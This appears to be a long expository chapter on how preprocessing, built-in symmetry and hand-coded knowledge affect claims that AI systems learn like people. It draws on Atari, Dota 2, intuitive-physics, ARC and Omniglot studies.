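A program can look at the same video game screen as a person, which seems to avoid these problems. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 Atari games using the same design and settings for all of them, but its designers had put several steps between the console and the network. They reported that it received only the pixels and the game score. *Learning to Play* similarly describes a 2013 network as learning Atari games "just from looking at the video pixels".

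| Step | What the designers did | What it assumes or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Removing flicker | Kept the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames | An object that the console draws only in every other frame is still there |
| Shrinking | Turned 210 × 160 colour pixels into 84 × 84 grey ones | Colour and fine detail rarely matter |
| Stacking frames | Supplied the four most recent processed frames together | Movement matters |
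| Skipping frames | Let the network choose at every fourth frame and repeated its action in between | A useful action lasts at least a fifteenth of a second |
| Clipping rewards | Counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 | One set of learning settings can suit all the games |
| Reducing the actions | Offered only the controls that have an effect in each game, between 4 and 18 | Which controls work |
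| Marking lost lives | Treated a lost life as the end of the game during training | Losing a life is bad |

None of these steps gives the network any information about what a ghost or a ladder is. All but the last two are the same for every game, and those two supply facts about a particular game. Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers drop both and give every program all 18 actions.

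The general steps still make the problem much smaller. A frame shrinks from 33,600 colour pixels to 7,056 grey ones, and a minute of play requires 900 decisions instead of 3,600. Some steps also remove information that a person would use. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping, both rewards count as 1.

The human score came from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, more than 450 times the tester's practice time. Its developers counted a score over 75% of the tester's as human-level, and DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games.

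DQN also lacked the tester's earlier experience of games and the world, and its input reached back only about a quarter of a second. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch keys and open doors before earning many points. Dubey and colleagues' masking experiments suggest that much of a person's advantage in such a game comes from recognising the key and the door. It therefore doesn't follow from the 29 games that DQN learned like the tester, or from the score of zero that its learning method was worse than a person's.

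### OpenAI Five's view of the game

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a large map, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It took its input directly from the game's software instead of from the screen. At every decision, each of its five players received about 16,000 numbers describing the position, health and other properties of everything the team could currently see. OpenAI chose this format because producing and processing images for all the training games would have required far more computing power.

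A human player can access nearly all the same facts, but not all at once. People have to move the camera, click on a character to check its equipment, and remember what they saw elsewhere on the map. OpenAI Five received a complete and exact update seven or eight times a second, though its designers delayed its reactions to about a fifth of a second, which is closer to human speed.

They also wrote fixed scripts for parts of the game, including which items to buy and in what order the heroes learned their abilities. During training, the program earned points for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, as well as for winning. Both teams were limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. The victory is good evidence that a program can learn to coordinate a team and plan ahead in a complicated game, but no evidence that this program could have followed the game on a screen.

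In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) argue that a game-playing program should play from the same pixels that human players see. They point out that many earlier systems instead used quantities that engineers had prepared for one particular game. Their own model, Pixels2Play, watches the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating recordings of people, so it started with human examples of good play. It could play most of the games it had trained on, and the researchers judged by eye that it played at the level of a human novice.

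Even with this approach, the designers had to make decisions about input. The model played worse at first because the training videos were compressed and the live game was not, and because two pieces of software resized the images differently. A person would hardly notice such differences. The researchers fixed the problem by using the same resizing method for both and varying the compression during training. They also left the model's previous key presses out of its input, because it had tended to repeat them instead of reacting to the picture. People know which keys they are holding down, so the model received less information than a human player in this respect.

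### Marked objects in tests of intuitive physics

Some networks tested on intuitive physics receive scenes already divided into objects and others do not, so comparing them can show what this one kind of preparation contributes. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind built PLATO, a network that learns how objects behave by predicting what will happen next in a video. It trained on about 300,000 computer-generated videos of simple objects rolling, falling and colliding. Each frame came with masks marking the pixels that belong to each object. PLATO turned each masked object into a short list of numbers and predicted its next state from the earlier states of all the objects in the scene.

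The researchers tested five ideas that developmental psychologists have studied in infants: objects continue to exist when hidden, move along unbroken paths, do not pass through one another, keep their shape and colour, and do not change direction without a cause. For each idea, the researchers made thousands of matched sets of videos, each with two possible and two impossible events. They compared prediction errors, as Garrido and colleagues later did with V-JEPA. PLATO's errors were larger for the impossible events on all five ideas, and the effect remained when it had trained on only 28 hours of video. Similar networks that summarised the whole scene in one list of numbers, without representing objects separately, did much worse.

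This comparison supports the view that dividing a scene into objects helps a network learn physics. But the masks supplied a large part of what infants have to work out for themselves. In Kellman and Spelke's experiment, infants had to work out whether the two visible ends of a rod belonged to one object. The software that draws an artificial scene records which object each pixel comes from, so it would give both ends the same label. PLATO also didn't have to match objects from one frame to the next. We therefore can't infer from its success whether infants are born able to find objects or learn to do it.

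V-JEPA had no object masks and still got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right, so a network can pass such a test without anyone marking the objects for it. If it learned to represent objects in some form, it did so without a designer's instructions.

V-JEPA succeeded where the networks that Piloto's team trained without separate objects did badly, partly because it was larger and trained on ordinary videos instead of simple artificial scenes. It also predicts summaries instead of pixels, which seems to matter because a pixel-predicting network that Garrido and colleagues tested scored much closer to chance. The comparison networks in the PLATO study may therefore have failed for reasons other than a lack of built-in objects.

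The two systems took different tests, so their results don't show which is better at physics. PLATO's errors distinguished possible from impossible events in which solid objects meet, and V-JEPA had struggled with such events. But PLATO had masks and a design that related each object to the others. Built-in objects might help most when several things interact. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network with and without masks and test both versions on the same videos.

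### Giving people and machines the same input

Researchers can measure what the designers' preparation contributed by running the system again on raw input. DeepMind did something close to this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz by five games to none. It could see every visible part of the map at once, whereas Komincz had to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to choose where to point a camera. This version was almost level with the earlier one in the company's internal ratings, but it lost its only public game against Komincz in January 2019.

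One game is weak evidence. The new version may have lost because of the camera, because it had trained for seven days instead of fourteen, or because Komincz had experience from the earlier matches. A useful rerun would change only the camera. It would also have to count any extra practice the system needed to learn to see, since the prepared input had saved it that practice.

The alternative is to give people the processed input. They could solve a Raven's problem from a written list of shapes and lines, or play an Atari game on a small grey screen that accepts a new move fifteen times a second. If they do better than with the original input, the processing made the task easier for them and may well have helped the machine too. If they do worse, the processing may have removed something they rely on. Dubey and colleagues changed people's input for a related purpose when they replaced the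 objects in their game with plain blocks.

Some machine inputs can't be given to people in a way that makes the comparison fair. Nobody can read the 16,000 numbers that OpenAI Five receives several times a second, and if they were turned into a picture, people would have to interpret a screen, which OpenAI Five never had to do. Researchers could mimic PLATO's object masks by showing people its videos with each object in its own bright colour, but this probably wouldn't help adults, who can already see where one object ends and another begins. For these systems, the better test is to give the machine raw screen images or unmasked video.

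## Architectures and training that assume symmetry

Even a network that receives raw pixels can start with an assumption about them. Most image networks treat a shape as the same wherever it appears, so what they learn about a star in one corner also applies in the other three. The programs in the Game of Hidden Rules had to learn this from practice, while the people they competed with already knew it. Designers can build the assumption into a network's connections or its training examples, and both methods reduce the number of original examples the network needs.

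### One filter for the whole picture

The mathematical name for this property is equivariance: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, write it as

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the network and g is a transformation, such as moving everything one cell to the right. The left side is the result of transforming the input and then running the network. The right side is the result of running the network and then transforming its output. The network is equivariant if the two sides are equal for every input and every transformation in a chosen set.

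For example, let f replace each cell in a row with its value minus the value of its left neighbour. It turns 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. If the 5 starts one cell further right, the output also moves one cell right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, because f does the same calculation at every cell.

Convolution does the same with pictures. Suppose one layer of a network turns a map of 32 by 32 cells into another map of that size. Each map has 1,024 cells, so connecting every input cell to every output cell takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. If each output cell depends only on the 3 by 3 block around the matching input cell, the layer needs nine weights per output cell, or 9,216 in total if we ignore the edges. If it also uses the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position, it needs only those nine.

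The step from 1,048,576 to 9,216 assumes that nearby cells are related. The step from 9,216 to 9 assumes that position doesn't matter, and only this step makes the layer equivariant. Without it, the network would have to learn to detect a vertical edge separately in each of 1,024 places. Real layers use many filters, but the saving applies to each one.

Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. A network that names the animal in a photograph should give the same name when the animal moves, so its final answer should be invariant. Its inner layers still need to represent where things are. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that invariant features can't show whether parts are in the right arrangement, such as two eyes above a mouth.

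Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found violations even in networks designed for equivariance, mainly because a grid of pixels can't represent very fine detail. It also found that a network's size, data and training method could affect its equivariance more than its architecture did. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to tell how equivariant a trained network is.

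### Rotations and reflections

Ordinary convolution handles shifts but not rotations. A filter that detects vertical edges misses the same edges after a quarter turn, so the network has to learn another filter for horizontal ones. Cohen and Welling removed this duplication with group-equivariant networks. A group is a set of transformations that can all be undone, and in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set. Quarter turns are an example, since two make a half turn and four restore the original picture.

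In a network designed for rotational symmetry, the first layer applies each learned filter in four orientations, producing one map for each. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and makes the four maps change places in a cycle. Later layers process all four maps with filters that rotate and cycle in the same way, so a quarter turn of the image has this effect at every layer. Adding mirror images raises the number of orientations to eight.

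Cohen and Welling compared three networks on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the digits, while a network with about as many weights that applied each filter in four orientations misclassified 2.28%. A version of the second network that discarded orientation after every layer misclassified 3.21%, which supports their argument for keeping track of how features are arranged.

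They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Building eight orientations into a 44-layer network reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46%, although the symmetry doesn't hold for these photographs, in which objects usually appear upright. One likely reason is that edges and corners occur in every orientation even when whole objects don't.

Building in a false symmetry can also make a network perform worse. A network whose answer ignores rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) measured this harm by training networks on an artificial pattern of petals around a centre, which looked the same after a turn of one petal. One network averaged its answers over all the correct turns, another averaged over the same number of turns at a wrong angle, and a third did no averaging. Each had 1,185 weights. The network with the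 wrong angle did worse than the one with no built-in symmetry.

In theory, a correct symmetry with n transformations should reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n, because each example stands for n examples. The program that counted switches benefited in a similar way, since it treated all settings with the same count as one case. Adly's estimate for the correct symmetry roughly matched the theory, but the more cautious of the two margins of error included no effect. Adly calls the study exploratory and is most confident in the result for the wrong angle.

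### The same assumption in the training data

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples so that the network learns to treat each copy like the original. For example, designers who want a network to ignore mirror reversal can add a flipped copy of every cat photograph, also labeled "cat", without changing the architecture. The architecture still allows the network to respond differently to the two images, but training corrects it when it does.

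A single ARC example can produce a very large number of copies. Each grid has eight versions, made up of four rotations and the mirror image of each. If the background colour stays fixed, the other nine of ARC's ten colours can be swapped among themselves in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways. This gives up to 8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040 versions of one example, as long as the input and output grids change together. Many of these versions are identical when an example uses only a few colours. An example with three colours besides the background has 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 different recolourings and at most 4,032 versions.

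Each copy rests on the assumption that the puzzle's rule does not depend on particular colours or directions, which is not always true. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) give the example of gravity. If coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid, they "fall" sideways after a quarter turn. The copy is still a sensible puzzle, but it has a different rule. Hu and colleagues therefore give each rotated or recoloured version its own label, so that their network can learn a separate rule for it.

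Augmentation and built-in symmetry can partly replace each other. On the rotated digits, *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) lists an error of 3.50% for an ordinary network with augmentation, about halfway between Cohen and Welling's two results. On CIFAR-10, adding flipped and slightly shifted photographs reduced the ordinary network's error from 9.45% to 5.61%, lower than the eight-orientation network's error without augmentation. When both networks were trained with augmentation, the eight-orientation network's lead shrank from 3 percentage points to 0.7.

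Adly's experiment shows that how a network is tested matters too. A network that saw every rotated copy during training, but only one version of each point in the test, did not reach the target accuracy in cases where the symmetric network did. When it also averaged its answers over all the copies in the test, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because the two were then doing the same calculation.

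A network trained with augmentation is usually only approximately symmetric. In *SEIS* (2026), augmentation raised an equivariance score in the deeper layers of an image network from about 0.45 to about 0.62. Some symmetries are easier to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points. It needed a few altered copies to learn to ignore changes of position and size, and more for rotations. It did worst with stretching and other changes that alter angles.

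This transformer's structure made rotations easier to learn, although nobody had designed it for them. A transformer compares points by multiplying their coordinates together, and in the simplest case, rotating the whole object doesn't change the results. Even a general-purpose design therefore has an inductive bias toward some symmetries.

### ARC systems without a language model

In 2025, several small networks solved a substantial share of the original ARC puzzles. They started with random weights and trained only on ARC puzzles and closely related ones. Their results show how much a score can depend on assumptions about space and colour.

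The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, has 27 million weights and scored 41% on ARC's public evaluation puzzles. Its developers attributed this score to a brain-inspired design that pairs a slow planning module with a fast one. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC competitions, reports a score of 32% on puzzles that are not available online. In its ablations, an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM. Feeding each answer back into the network for correction mattered more, with a single round adding 13 points.

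Augmentation was also critical. HRM's developers created up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the best score and 30 came within 4% of it.

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new input grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It must already have learned what the label means by training on those pairs. Its training therefore included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers it had to find. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training, HRM still scored 31%. Most of its success came from training on altered copies of the evaluation puzzles' example pairs.

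The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified this design. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), it has a single network of 7 million weights, plus a set of learned numbers for each puzzle. Hu and colleagues list its score as 44.6%. TRM answers 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle, reverses the alterations and submits the most common results. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this vote raised TRM's score by 10.75 points over answering only a single unaltered version. It also found that TRM solved no puzzles when their labels were replaced with blank or random ones.

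Hu and colleagues treated the puzzles as pictures. Their model, VARC, has 18 million weights and scored 54.5%. It places each grid on a larger canvas and processes the canvas in small patches, as image networks often do. The researchers started from a version that numbered the cells in one long line, then added assumptions about pictures one at a time.

| Change to the model | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
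|---|---|---|
| Cells numbered in one line | 26.8 | – |
| Rows and columns marked separately | 43.0 | 16.2 |
| Patches that can contain several cells | 45.4 | 2.4 |
| Grids placed at random positions | 48.3 | 2.9 |
| Grids enlarged by random amounts | 54.5 | 6.2 |

Assumptions about visual layout, position and size therefore doubled the score. The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes were made. Removing the separate rows and columns from the finished model lowered the score by only 3.5 points. The assumptions probably overlap, as the visual cues did in Dubey and colleagues' video game.

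More built-in symmetry did not always improve scores. Hu and colleagues also tried convolutional networks, which share their filters across the whole canvas, and the best one scored 48.3%.

An earlier experiment suggests that examples can't easily replace these assumptions. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li and Xu (2024) trained a standard image transformer separately on each of 400 ARC puzzles. It failed most of them even with a million examples per puzzle. With added information about two-dimensional layout and objects, it solved nearly every test grid for more than half of the puzzles. Each network was trained on many examples of a single rule, so the experiment didn't test ARC's main difficulty, which is finding a new rule from about three examples.

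VARC also voted over 510 altered views of each puzzle, which raised the share of correct first answers from 35.9% to 49.8%. Most of its training examples came from RE-ARC, a set of programs that Michael Hodel wrote to generate new examples for each of the 400 training puzzles. Without these examples, VARC scored 31.5%. Writing such a program requires working out the puzzle's rule, so the examples contain a person's knowledge of 400 rules.

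VARC still solved 26.4% with no training on other puzzles. Hu and colleagues say that this suggests some puzzles "can be solved *tabula rasa*", or from a blank slate. But although the network's weights started out blank, its design already included rows, columns and patches. The training procedure also made 50 altered versions of each new puzzle by flipping, turning and recolouring the examples. If a puzzle has three example pairs, 100 rounds of training on the original and its copies add up to 15,300 presentations.

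A combination of several VARC models scored 60.4% on the original ARC puzzles, and Hu and colleagues describe this as closing the gap to average human performance, which they list as 60.2%. The best human score they list is 98%, and some systems built on large language models scored higher than VARC at the time, up to 79.6%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the combined models scored only 11.1%.

The match with the human average doesn't show that VARC learns as efficiently as people. It had trained on about 400,000 example pairs from other puzzles, whereas people solve an original ARC puzzle in about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. But VARC had seen only ARC grids, while the people had a lifetime of visual experience. *ARC-AGI-3* counts symmetry and rotation among the core knowledge its designers expect every player to have. VARC got similar assumptions from its design and its altered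 examples.

### Symmetries of human vision

Human vision only partly shares the symmetries of these networks, so building them in does not simply give the machine something that people already have. People easily recognise a familiar object when it moves to another part of the scene, but they see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. They often deal with a shift by moving their eyes to bring the object back to the centre.

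Some machines use a similar method, called canonicalization. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, explains that such a system first turns each input into a standard position and then passes it to an ordinary network. However, the standard position can be hard to determine. If an almost perfect sphere has one tiny dent, replacing the dent with one elsewhere barely changes the shape but can greatly change how the system turns it.

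People handle rotations less well than shifts. In 1969 the psychologist Robert Yin showed that turning pictures upside down impaired recognition of faces more than recognition of other things people usually see upright, such as houses. In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard asked people whether tilted letters were normal or mirror-reversed, and people took longer the further the letter was from upright. A network with built-in symmetry under quarter turns is equally accurate and equally fast in all four orientations.

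An exactly symmetric network can have stronger built-in assumptions than people do. In many typefaces, b, d, p and q are the same shape rotated or reflected. People learn to tell them apart, although children often confuse b and d at first. A network whose final output stays the same when its input is rotated or reflected cannot learn the difference from any number of examples.

If a network with built-in rotational symmetry beats people at recognising rotated shapes, part of its advantage comes from its design. An ordinary network's poor performance on upside-down faces is not evidence that it sees less like a person, because people also do badly with them.

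Designers can also build in weaker symmetries, for example by augmenting photographs with small tilts instead of full rotations. The networks in *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019) concentrate on transformations that occur together in the data. People's trouble with upside-down faces may have a similar source, since nearly all the faces they see are upright. But inborn preferences for upright faces could produce the same result, so we can't tell from the symmetries of adult vision which part of them came from experience.

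### Symmetry as data and computing grow

Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry still helps when a network has plenty of data and computing power. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry in its architecture. AlphaFold 3 dropped it and relied on data augmentation, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues point out that many other systems have done the same. A common view is that a large enough network will learn symmetry for itself.

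Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Given a simulated scene of falling and colliding objects at two moments, each network had to predict where everything would be at the next moment. When data were scarce, the equivariant transformer did much better. Data augmentation closed this gap, but only when the ordinary transformer went through the same data thousands of times.

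With practically unlimited data, the symmetric version still had about half the ordinary transformer's error at every computing budget, from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. Based on the formulas Brehmer and colleagues fitted, its error was 44% of the ordinary transformer's at the smallest budget and 55% at the largest. The difference between these percentages is within the margin of error, so the advantage may well have been constant.

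Brehmer and colleagues describe even their ordinary transformer as hardly "free from inductive biases". It ignored the order in which the pieces of a scene were listed, and it was built to move each object as one rigid body. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one symmetry to a network that already had others. The researchers also measured computation in operations rather than hours, although symmetric networks often use computer chips less efficiently. The largest language models of the time had used about a million times as much computing power as the largest networks in the experiment.

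The advantage of built-in rotational symmetry grew with scale when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The error fell in proportion to C<sup>−γ</sup>, where C is the amount of computing and a larger γ means faster improvement. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry and 0.40 for the symmetric network with the most detailed geometric features. Halving the error would take about 130 times as much computing for the first network and about six times as much for the second.

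Augmentation did not improve the exponent. It kept the ordinary network from memorising a small dataset during 100 passes over the same molecules, but the symmetric network's lead continued to grow.

These results can't all be due to symmetry, because the networks also differed in other ways. Within one fully symmetric design, more detailed geometric features also improved the exponent, even though the symmetry stayed the same. Brehmer and colleagues compared two more similar architectures and found no clear difference in exponent. They also used a different task, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

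Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), augmented networks seemed to approach symmetric ones as training continued, but the researchers expect that closing the gap would take extremely many passes through the data. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), which concerns small-scale motion in fluid simulations, symmetry helped most in small networks with little data. It gave no advantage when the network received data from only a single point in the fluid, probably because one point contained too little information. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) builds rotations and reflections into image transformers, and leaves open whether the gains last at larger scale.

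The evidence that assuming symmetry helps is strongest when data are scarce. Whether the benefit lasts with more data seems to depend on the task and the rest of the network's design.

### What counts as an example

The dispute about scale matters for any claim that people need less data than machines. If a built-in symmetry always reduced the data a network needs by the same factor, such as eight, researchers could measure that factor once and allow for it in every comparison with people.

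If the symmetry changes the rate of improvement, no single correction works. When data was the limiting factor, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found exponents of 0.31 for the network without rotational symmetry and 0.75 for the most detailed symmetric one. Halving the error therefore takes about 9.4 times as much data for the first network and 2.5 times as much for the second. If both need the same amount of data to reach a given error, the first needs 3.7 times as much as the second after one halving and about 50 times as much after three. A statement such as "people need a hundred times fewer examples than machines" would therefore have to specify both the level of skill and the network's architecture.

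With augmentation, Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer matched the symmetric one using the same small set of original examples, but it needed altered copies of them and thousands of passes through the data. Its poor result without augmentation therefore did not mean that the examples contained too little information. The designers could make up for the missing symmetry by changing the training procedure, so the number of original examples a network needs depends on that procedure as well as on the network's design.

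The number of training examples is ambiguous because it depends on whether altered copies count. ARC Prize describes HRM's headline claim as a score of 41% with only 1,000 training puzzles, but HRM's developers made up to 1,000 versions of each, or nearly a million in all. VARC learns a new puzzle from about three example pairs, or from about 15,000 presentations if altered copies are included. The smaller number is the fair measure of how much information the puzzle provided, while the larger one measures how much practice the network had. The difference between them depends on the designers' belief that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves it essentially the same.

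## Rules, simulators and concepts supplied by designers

Symmetry is a general assumption that designers can build in without knowing much about a task. Some systems start with far more specific knowledge, such as how a pen draws a letter, what can happen when two objects in a video game touch, or how a knight moves. Designers supply this manually encoded knowledge, and the system learns only the details they left open. Some of the best-known claims that a machine learns as fast as people, or learns from nothing, are about such systems.

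### A program that draws letters

People can usually recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, tested whether a program could do the same. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and recorded the pen strokes as well as the finished images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for drawing it.

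The designers supplied the form of these drawing programs. A character consists of strokes, each lasting from when the pen touches the page until it lifts. A stroke consists of simpler movements separated by brief pauses. Each new stroke starts at the beginning of an earlier one, at its end, somewhere along it, or separately from the others. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke plus a vertical one that starts halfway along it. The model also includes the small variations in people's hand movements and the way ink marks the page, so one program can produce many slightly different Ts.

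BPL learned the details from 30 of the alphabets, which contain 964 characters. These details include how many strokes a character tends to have, which movements are common, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. When BPL receives a single image of a new character, it searches for the drawing programs most likely to have produced it. It then adjusts those programs to fit other images, and a good fit suggests that an image shows the same character.

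In the main test, the learner saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from one alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. Forty people had an error rate of 4.5%, but they answered quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy, so people can probably do better. BPL's error rate was 3.3%. A convolutional network trained on the same background characters had an error rate of 13.5%, and the best network of the time, which also trained on altered copies, had one of 8.0%.

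Both the built-in structure and the learned details reduced BPL's errors. When the researchers limited BPL to one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as the convolutional network's. When they disrupted what it had learned about variation between drawings, the rate rose to 11.0%.

Knowledge of strokes helps even a very simple program. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes one that splits characters into strokes, fits a curve to each stroke and picks the character whose curves are closest. Without any practice on other alphabets, the program got 92.25% of the answers right, slightly better than the best network of 2015.

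The built-in structure also made up for missing experience. With only five background alphabets, BPL's error rate was 4.3% or 4.0%, depending on which five the researchers used, while the convolutional network's rose to more than 22%. However, the systems differed in training data as well as design, because BPL had learned from recordings of the pen's movements in addition to the images that the networks were given.

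### Later networks on Omniglot

Within three years, several networks had error rates below 4.5%, but under easier conditions. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes two common changes. Many researchers mixed characters from different alphabets in the test, which makes the characters easier to tell apart. They also rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated every rotated version as a new character, which gave the networks four times as many characters to train on.

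The table gives error rates in percent. People appear only in the first column because they took the original test without any of the training.

| Learner | Original test, 30 alphabets | Original test, 5 alphabets | Original test, rotated characters added | Mixed alphabets, rotated characters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.0–4.3 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 | – | – |
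| Recursive cortical network | 7.3 | – | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Graph network | – | – | – | 2.6 |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The prototypical network's error rate rose from 4.0%, which looks as good as human performance, to 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it with the original background characters for the test that people had taken. With five alphabets, it was about 30%. That condition is the closest to human experience, because most people know only one or a few alphabets.

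The attentive recurrent comparator beat people on the original test, but it had trained on distorted images and on extra characters made by rotating existing ones. Lake and colleagues accept the distortions as a substitute for what human vision already ignores. They object more to the extra characters, because people don't need thousands of them.

According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), BPL had until then held the record on the original test without augmentation. The paper's network, which has a built-in mechanism for comparing parts of two images, surpassed both BPL and people. Researchers still use easier conditions, as in *Where to Bind Matters* (2026), which pools all of Omniglot's characters and trains on 1,298 of them. A network may therefore have already trained on other characters from the test character's alphabet.

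Recognition was only one of five Omniglot tasks. In another, BPL drew new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges who compared its drawings with people's could tell which were the machine's 52% of the time, barely better than chance. By 2019, no newer model had attempted all five tasks.

BPL's results are good evidence that a learner who knows how people draw characters can recognise a new one from a single example, but they don't show how people get that knowledge. The participants were adults who had been writing for years, and BPL's designers supplied its concept of a stroke. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the model is "prewired", and suggest that it might be learned too. They also propose giving the recognition test to infants who have not yet begun to scribble.

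### Arcade games in a language the learner shares

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues took a similar approach to video games in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). They compared their program EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple arcade-style games. Each person played six games, so 20 people played each one. The players knew which keys they could press but not what the keys did in a particular game or how to win. As in the games that Botos and colleagues used, every object was a block of plain colour.

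EMPA received a list of the objects and their locations, so it didn't have to interpret the screen. Its designers specified which object it controlled and which ones were walls. They also supplied the kinds of rule a game could have, using a subset of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). An object can stay still, move at random, travel in a straight line, or chase or avoid something. Objects affect each other only when they touch, and EMPA considers 14 possible effects, such as one object destroying or teleporting the other. The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero, for example when no diamonds are left.

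EMPA had to learn which of these possibilities applied to each colour. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible games, but EMPA's built-in assumptions reduce the problem to a short list of experiments. It assumes that objects of the same colour behave alike and that the same contact always has the same effect, so one collision reveals most of what it needs to know about two colours. Ten colours form only 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. EMPA tries to make each untested pair touch, and repeats some tests because an effect can depend on what the player is carrying. It then plans its moves by simulating the game with the rules it has inferred.

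Tsividis and colleagues measured both how far players got and how quickly:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In the game *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key and then a door. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN, a successor to the Atari network DQN, won two levels in 250,000 steps. If the count stops at 250,000 steps, its efficiency was 2/5 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

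EMPA and people had similar learning curves (levels won against steps taken) in most games. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average in 79 of the 90 games, and above that average in about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, a more advanced network, did no better on average.

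Much of this gap follows from the way Double DQN learns. It received only pixels, and it started with random moves, which it gradually replaced over its first 100,000 steps. People usually finished within 1,000 steps, when Double DQN was still choosing about 99% of its moves at random. Shorter periods of random play worked less well. The researchers intended the networks as a way to measure how much human-like knowledge could help, not as a rival account of human learning.

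EMPA also had advantages that the number of steps doesn't measure. The games paused until it made its next move but kept running while people thought, and EMPA could spend up to 24 hours on each game. But it lacked some knowledge that people have. Its designers had not built in the fact that games usually have only one way to win, so it sometimes kept exploring when people would have repeated what worked.

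### Two explanations for EMPA's speed

EMPA's results suggest that people learn games quickly largely because of what they already know. EMPA had concepts similar to people's and learned at a similar rate, and people slowed down when Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that connected a game to what players already knew. If this explanation is right, a fairly ordinary learning method could match people if it had the right priors.

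But the games may also have suited EMPA unusually well. All of them use VGDL, and EMPA looks for rules written in a subset of the same language, so it nearly always had a suitable concept for what it encountered. People had no such guarantee, since their concepts came from everyday life and other games, and they could imagine countless rules that VGDL does not allow. Seventeen of the 27 basic games came from an existing competition and weren't invented for EMPA, but the competition used VGDL too. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether EMPA's approach would work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

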